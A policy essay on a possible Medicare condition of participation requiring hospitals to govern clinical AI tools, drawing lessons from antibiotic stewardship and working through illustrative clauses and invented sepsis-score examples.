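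Antibiotic stewardship grew out of an established medical specialty. Infectious disease physicians had their own training, examinations and professional society, and that society helped write the guidelines of 1997 and 2007. Hospitals therefore at least knew what background to look for in a programme leader.

The nearest equivalent for AI is clinical informatics, a recognised medical subspecialty in the US since 2011. Its specialists know health-record systems well, but their training was not designed mainly for testing AI models. *Algorithmic Consultants to Unlock Safe Clinical AI* proposes building the role of algorithmic consultant on enhanced informatics training, while still expecting ordinary clinicians to understand the basics. Training enough consultants for thousands of hospitals would take years.

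The difference in available expertise is smaller than it looks. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy* cites CDC data showing that fewer than half of antibiotic stewardship programmes have a physician leader trained in infectious disease, and many institutions have no access to such a specialist. Nearly every hospital set up a programme anyway, often by sending a staff pharmacist on a course. A shortage of AI experts therefore does not justify exempting hospitals from oversight, though it will probably make their programmes weak at first.

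Antibiotic stewards without specialist training could check prescriptions against national guidelines, but their AI counterparts have no agreed standard for judging a model. A pharmacist who doubts a ten-day prescription for pneumonia can look up the recommended length of treatment, whereas there is no agreed figure for how many cases a sepsis model should catch or how many false alarms are too many. Hashimoto and colleagues want specialty societies to advise hospitals on training staff to use particular tools, and suggest using the societies' shared clinical databases to find models that are losing accuracy. Small hospitals could also share an expert by video, as the Intermountain hospitals did with infectious disease specialists. But that expert would still have to decide whether a model performs well enough, and two experts could reasonably disagree about the same model.

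## What a federal requirement for AI programmes would have to specify

There is no agreed figure for how many sepsis cases a model should catch, so a federal rule could not sensibly set a pass mark. It could instead require hospitals to measure how their tools perform and act on the results. Several people have suggested doing this through Medicare's conditions of participation, but the best-known proposals do not draft the clauses.

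### Proposals to use Medicare's conditions

Michelle Mello is a professor of law and health policy at Stanford who helps vet the AI tools in the university's hospitals. In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, Mello (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee that Medicare could require hospitals to have a process for vetting any AI tool that affects patient care and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. She did not want Congress to write detailed standards into law, because nobody could know which standards would be best in two years. Under her proposal, experts would first agree on national standards, and agencies would then require hospitals to follow them.

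In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, Mello (2025) compared the idea with research ethics. The federal government requires an institution to show that it has a board to judge each federally funded experiment on human subjects, rather than judging the experiments itself.

Mark Sendak, who leads data science at Duke's health innovation institute, spoke at the same Senate hearing as Mello. In *Written Testimony*, Sendak (2024) said Medicare could require hospitals to adopt safeguards developed by a partnership of about twenty organisations, but he thought these would help only the few hospitals already using AI heavily. He said most hospitals had no money or staff for it and depended entirely on their record vendor for technical help. Generative AI has since reached about three-quarters of hospitals, so many of the hospitals he worried about now have the tools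 but still lack the staff.

Others think CMS already has the rule it needs. Fleisher and Economou-Zavlanos (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Be Regulated Using Current Patient Safety Procedures and Infrastructure*, argued that the existing conditions oblige hospitals to write policies on AI, including the qualifications of the staff who use it and those who watch for safety problems. CMS could investigate a death or serious error that involved AI and demand a plan to correct the cause, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, HHS can use existing federal authority to regulate AI safety*. The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents investor-owned hospitals, also relies on the existing conditions and warned in *U.S. Senate HELP Committee on Improving Patient Outcomes Through Next Gen Care* (2026) that duplicate mandates would slow innovation and could weaken oversight.

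The antibiotic history suggests that general duties alone would not be enough for AI. Before 2019, Medicare already required hospitals to control infections and run a quality programme, but CMS still decided that stewardship needed its own clauses. As a quick first step under the existing conditions, CMS could add AI questions to its hospital surveys for information only, as it once did for stewardship, without waiting for a new rule.

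A new condition might also face a legal challenge. Mello pointed out in 2024 that courts increasingly expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates something as important as AI. CMS would probably have a stronger legal case for requiring hospitals to supervise their own care than for setting standards for the software itself.

### An illustrative condition, clause by clause

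The seven clauses below are illustrative, and no agency has proposed them. The clauses on local validation and monitoring are based on Mello's vetting and monitoring duties. Those on the leader, guidance and documented results follow the antibiotic stewardship condition, and the other two address problems that software creates.

| Illustrative clause | What a surveyor could check | What would satisfy it on paper alone |
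|---|---|---|
| The governing body appoints a qualified leader | The leader's training and weekly hours, and the last tool the leader changed or refused | An extra line in the chief information officer's job description |
| The hospital keeps an inventory of AI tools that affect care, with the version and an owner for each | Whether the alerts and drafts that ward staff see are on the list | A list that someone compiled from purchasing records the week before |
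| The programme follows nationally recognised guidance | How the hospital applied the guidance to one particular tool | A policy that repeats the guidance's headings |
| The hospital validates each higher-risk tool on its own patients or similar ones | The test's dates, number of cases and choice of threshold | The vendor's brochure, or a test at a very different hospital |
| The hospital monitors each higher-risk tool in use | The latest results, and what staff did about the last bad one | A dashboard that nobody opens |
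| A named person on every shift can switch a tool off | Whether the night supervisor knows how, and what staff would do without the tool | A policy that leaves the decision to a committee that meets quarterly |
| The programme documents its results, including failures | Errors found, corrections made and whether they worked | Counts of tools reviewed and meetings held |

A surveyor could enforce the inventory requirement with almost no technical knowledge and no dispute over statistics, by asking a nurse which software sent the last alert and checking whether it is on the list. If it isn't, the hospital is in breach.

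The clause on guidance is the weakest. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) objects that this phrase leaves the hard questions unanswered. It does not settle, for example, whether every radiology report needs a disclaimer, so a surveyor could not cite a hospital for including one or for leaving it out.

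A clause on switching tools off matters more for AI than it did in the antibiotic condition, because one bad software update can affect every patient on the same day. But removing an alert is risky if nurses rely on it, so the clause has to cover what they would do instead.

The illustration deliberately has no clause on annual staff training, because a yearly AI course would invite the same criticism as annual training in emergency readiness. Since July 2025 hospitals have had to provide that training, record who took it and show that staff learned it. CMS estimated that this costs about $173 million and takes about 1.6 million staff hours a year. Gayed (2026), writing for investors in *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year*, reported that CMS proposed repealing the requirement in November 2026. CMS reasoned that other rules already make hospitals prove the same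 competence, so the training adds documentation without adding safety.

### The same sepsis score at two hospitals

Suppose that two hospitals use the same sepsis score. (The figures are invented.) One is a critical access hospital with 25 beds that treats 1,000 patients a year, 22 of them with sepsis. The other is an academic centre that treats 40,000 patients a year, 2,000 of them with sepsis.

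The academic centre can easily appoint a qualified leader, and its data scientists can do the testing. It would struggle more with the inventory, because its departments buy software separately, and with the off switch, because the emergency department, intensive care and the technology office may each think they own the score. The small hospital might give the leader's job to its stewardship pharmacist for half a day a week. Its inventory would be short, and most of the tools would come from the record vendor. If the vendor or a larger hospital runs the system, the small hospital may not control the off switch, and the clause would then have to accept a phone number that someone answers at night.

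The two hospitals differ most in their capacity for local validation. In three months of running the sepsis score without showing clinicians the results, the academic centre would collect about 500 sepsis cases. If the score caught 300 of them, the hospital could estimate the detection rate at 60%, give or take four percentage points. The small hospital would collect five or six cases, too few to estimate the rate usefully.

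A workable clause would therefore let small hospitals pool their data to measure accuracy, but still require each hospital to check the things that can only be checked on site, such as whether the score receives laboratory results overnight and whether the alert reaches a nurse on duty or a screen in an empty office. Mello similarly suggests that shared laboratories could evaluate models for poorer hospitals while each hospital examines how the tool fits into its own staff's work.

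The small hospital has an advantage in monitoring. One person could read the records of all 22 sepsis patients in a year and find out whether the score triggered an alert and what the nurse did next. The academic centre would have to rely on samples and on statistics that can mislead.

### Reading a ratio of observed to expected alerts

One such statistic would be an alert ratio, built like the SAAR for antibiotics. If 12% of patients normally set off an alert at the academic centre's threshold, 10,000 patients in a quarter should produce 1,200 alerts, counting only the first for each patient. The ratio is the observed number divided by 1,200. Here are three invented quarters:

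| Academic centre | Ordinary quarter | After a software update | After a cancer unit opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected alerts | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Observed alerts | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| **Alert ratio** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.25** |
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 500 | 650 |
| Sepsis patients who set off an alert | 300 | 200 | 390 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 60% | 40% | 60% |
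| Share of alerts that were right | 25% | 17% | 26% |

A surveyor who saw only the ratio would question the hospital about the cancer unit, where the score worked as well as before. The real failure came from the software update, which made the score miss 100 more patients with sepsis but also raise 100 more false alarms, so the total number of alerts stayed the same. A manager who wanted to bring the last quarter's ratio back to 1.00 could raise the threshold, but that would hide the change and probably make the score miss more patients with sepsis.

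At the small hospital, where patients are less sick, 20 alerts might be normal for a quarter. If it recorded 25, its ratio would also be 1.25, but chance alone would produce a ratio at least that high in about one of every seven quarters. At the academic centre, chance would almost never produce a ratio of 1.25. If a federal threshold treated the two ratios alike, small hospitals would end up looking for faults that don't exist.

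The ratio is still a good way to detect a breakdown. If a laboratory feed failed and alerts fell from 1,200 to 90, somebody would notice within days. Tracking the ratio would improve on the practice Mello describes, in which hospitals "monitor" a tool by checking that the software is on. The monitoring clause should require staff to read patients' records when the ratio moves sharply, and at fixed intervals even when it does not.

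### Arrangements or outcomes

Six of the seven illustrative clauses deal mainly with arrangements, and the antibiotic programmes showed that arrangements can reveal little about outcomes. John Ayers and colleagues want regulators to judge medical AI by whether patients benefit, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *Paper Calls for Patient-First Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Digital Health Insights describes the choice between measuring process and measuring outcomes as a familiar battle in healthcare.

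Outcomes would be the better test, but no one can trace them to the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes an observational study of 70 Medicare quality indicators between 2022 and 2025. Hospitals that used AI had favourable trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions, but unfavourable trends in readmissions and compliance with the sepsis measure. CMS could not fairly reward or punish an AI programme for a hospital's readmissions, because too many other things affect them.

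A hospital can measure how well a single AI tool performs. For a sepsis score, for example, it could report the share of sepsis cases caught, the share of alerts that were correct and how often staff responded. CMS could compare hospitals that use the same product without setting a target, much as it now collects antibiotic data. It should start collecting these data before the programme requirement takes effect, so that researchers have the baseline they lacked for antibiotics.

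Even with required reporting, some hospitals will treat the rest of the condition as a paperwork exercise, however it is worded. The best safeguard is probably to borrow the accreditors' tracer method and have the surveyor choose one recent alert, find the patient's record and ask the staff involved what they did.

### A slow rule for fast software

CMS proposed the antibiotic stewardship condition in June 2016, finalized it in September 2019 and gave surveyors detailed guidance only in 2022. A vendor might replace the language model in a note-drafting system several times in six years, and a rule describing the first version would be obsolete by the end.

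CMS can move faster than that. In July 2024 it proposed new obstetric standards as part of a payment rule that has to come out on time each year. Providers' representatives thought a condition of participation was too punitive a way to improve maternity care, according to HFMA's *A proposed Medicare condition of participation* (2024). The emergency readiness requirements took effect within a year of the proposal, and the obstetric training requirement was due to follow in January 2027. In November 2026, CMS proposed to repeal the training requirement as well, but acknowledged that it could not finalise the repeal before January. The requirement should therefore take effect, but it may not last long.

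Even a repeal takes time. The White House began reviewing the repeal on 2 July 2026, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers. CMS released it four months later and is taking comments until January 2027. Rules can also be slow when they have support within the government. In December 2025 CMS proposed a condition banning certain gender-related procedures for children and planned to finish within a year. After CMS received about 30,000 comments, its *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Condition of Participation* (2026) moved the deadline to the end of 2027.

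Some clinical AI changes more slowly than language models do. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release. A rule that took three years to write would still have come in time to make those hospitals ask why they were using it.

The pace of change in AI is therefore mainly a reason to choose carefully what goes in the regulation. A required accuracy score might go out of date when a vendor changes its model, but a duty to keep an inventory, or to have someone who can switch a tool off, would not. CMS could leave the tests for each type of tool to guidance, which it can revise without a new rule, and require retesting when the software changes rather than on a fixed schedule.

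This works only if CMS issues the guidance. In November 2019, the American Hospital Association was urging CMS to release long-awaited guidance on other conditions of participation, and complained that unclear expectations had led to confusion and unnecessary expense (AHA, 2019). An AI condition should set a deadline for CMS to issue its first guidance and each revision.

### Waiting for a template

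Another objection is that nobody yet knows what a good AI programme looks like. CDC's Core Elements had been available for two years, and thousands of hospitals had tried them, before CMS proposed the antibiotic condition. At the end of 2024, even academic medical centres lacked a consensus on best practice for AI, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Mayo Clinic. The Joint Commission and CHAI have since supplied a template, but it is little more than a year old. Vaidya reported on a separate AMA framework for AI agents in October 2026, which suggests that the guidance is still changing.

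This is a good reason to delay the clauses on validation and monitoring, which depend on methods that experts still dispute, but not the clauses requiring a leader, an inventory and an off switch. Hospitals will probably be better off knowing which models they have, whatever researchers learn about how to test a sepsis model.

A two-stage rule could stall after its first stage. Missouri made its antibiotic reporting requirement conditional on a particular federal rule, and the requirement still seems not to have taken effect. The second stage should therefore start automatically on a fixed date unless CMS acts to postpone it.

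### What vendors would have to do

A condition of participation binds hospitals, but vendors have much of the information hospitals would need. Mello told the House subcommittee that developers are not required to disclose any particular information when they pitch a tool, and that the law lets them disclaim liability and warranties. A vendor might know that its note-drafting system makes more mistakes when a patient brings a third person into the conversation. If it told the hospital, clinicians could check those notes more carefully.

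Vendors of certified record systems already have to disclose some of this. *ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the federal transparency rule, lists 31 items they must disclose for each predictive tool, including its known limitations and update history. The health technology office has proposed dropping the requirement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the change, according to HealthLeaders. MGMA, which represents medical practices, warned that practices could have to do more of the evaluation themselves and carry more of the liability if there is no clear framework, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

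CMS could reach vendors indirectly, by barring hospitals from using a higher-risk tool unless the vendor supplies test results and gives notice of updates. An academic centre could negotiate those terms more easily than a 25-bed hospital acting alone, but a vendor would find it hard to refuse if every Medicare hospital had to ask for them. A vendor might still refuse, and a small hospital would then have to turn off a tool that was helping. Imposing the duty on vendors directly would be safer, and the existing certification rule is the obvious place for it.

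The vendor's part is larger still for AI agents. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system for governing one such agent. The system uses controlled experiments to decide whether engineering changes go live, and tracks clinicians' feedback, technical performance and cost. Few hospitals could run a system like this for a product they had bought rather than built.

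### Who pays

CMS gave hospitals no money for stewardship staff, and an unfunded AI requirement would probably produce the same thinly staffed programmes. Mello notes that a tool that is cheap to buy can be expensive to monitor, and wants Medicare and Medicaid to help with the cost. Sendak asks for regional centres that would lend expertise to small hospitals. Congress previously funded 62 similar centres to help hospitals and doctors install electronic records.

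Hospitals are also asking for practical help. In June 2026, federal officials said the health sector's requests on AI included support with governance and help evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). When CMS proposed the antibiotic condition, AHA similarly asked for technical assistance for critical access hospitals.

Medicare already pays critical access hospitals according to their costs, which reduces the burden a little. If a part-time AI leader cost a hypothetical $60,000 a year and Medicare accounted for half of the hospital's costs, Medicare would pay roughly $30,000. But money would not supply the expertise. According to a legal analysis in JAMA, summarised by OR Manager (2025), hospitals could be left with fragmented responsibilities and wider disparities without a unified system for evaluating AI products. A shared testing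 service would help small hospitals more than extra funding, and CMS should have one running before it enforces the validation clause at those hospitals.

### Certification as a trial run

The Joint Commission's RUAIH certificate could make a federal requirement easier to introduce, or it could become an excuse for not having one. Because certification is voluntary, a long list of certified health systems would give no information about the independent hospitals that test none of their models.

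The certificate would be more useful as a test of which requirements belong in a federal rule. Joint Commission surveyors could record which requirements hospitals failed, which led to the discovery of a faulty tool, and which produced only documents. CMS could then keep the requirements that helped find problems. Unless the Joint Commission publishes these results, the certificate will do little to inform a rule, even if many hospitals earn it.

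### Would a mandate keep good tools out?

The federation's warning about slower innovation matters because delay can hurt patients. The October 2026 review of AI in hospitals cites a tool that moved suspected lung clots up the radiologists' queue and cut missed cases from 44.8% to 2.6%. A hospital with a miss rate near 44.8% should not spend a year on approval for such a tool.

Mello thinks a requirement would speed up adoption because distrust is slowing it. In research Mello cites, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and only a third trusted healthcare organisations to use it responsibly. But hospitals' use of generative AI roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025 without such a requirement, so distrust cannot have been much of an obstacle for tools that draft notes. Mello's argument is more plausible for tools that diagnose or recommend treatment,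 where doctors fear being blamed for a mistake.

Stanford's experience is better evidence that review need not keep a hospital from using AI tools. In most cases, its ethics team's recommendations led to better monitoring and training, and did not stop the hospital from using the tool. But Stanford has experts on hand, while a rural hospital might wait months for one. To limit such delays, the condition could let hospitals start using lower-risk tools immediately and review them during use, and it could set a time limit for decisions on the rest. The federation favours directing safeguards at higher-risk uses, so hospitals and regulators may disagree less about these provisions than about whether to have a condition at all.
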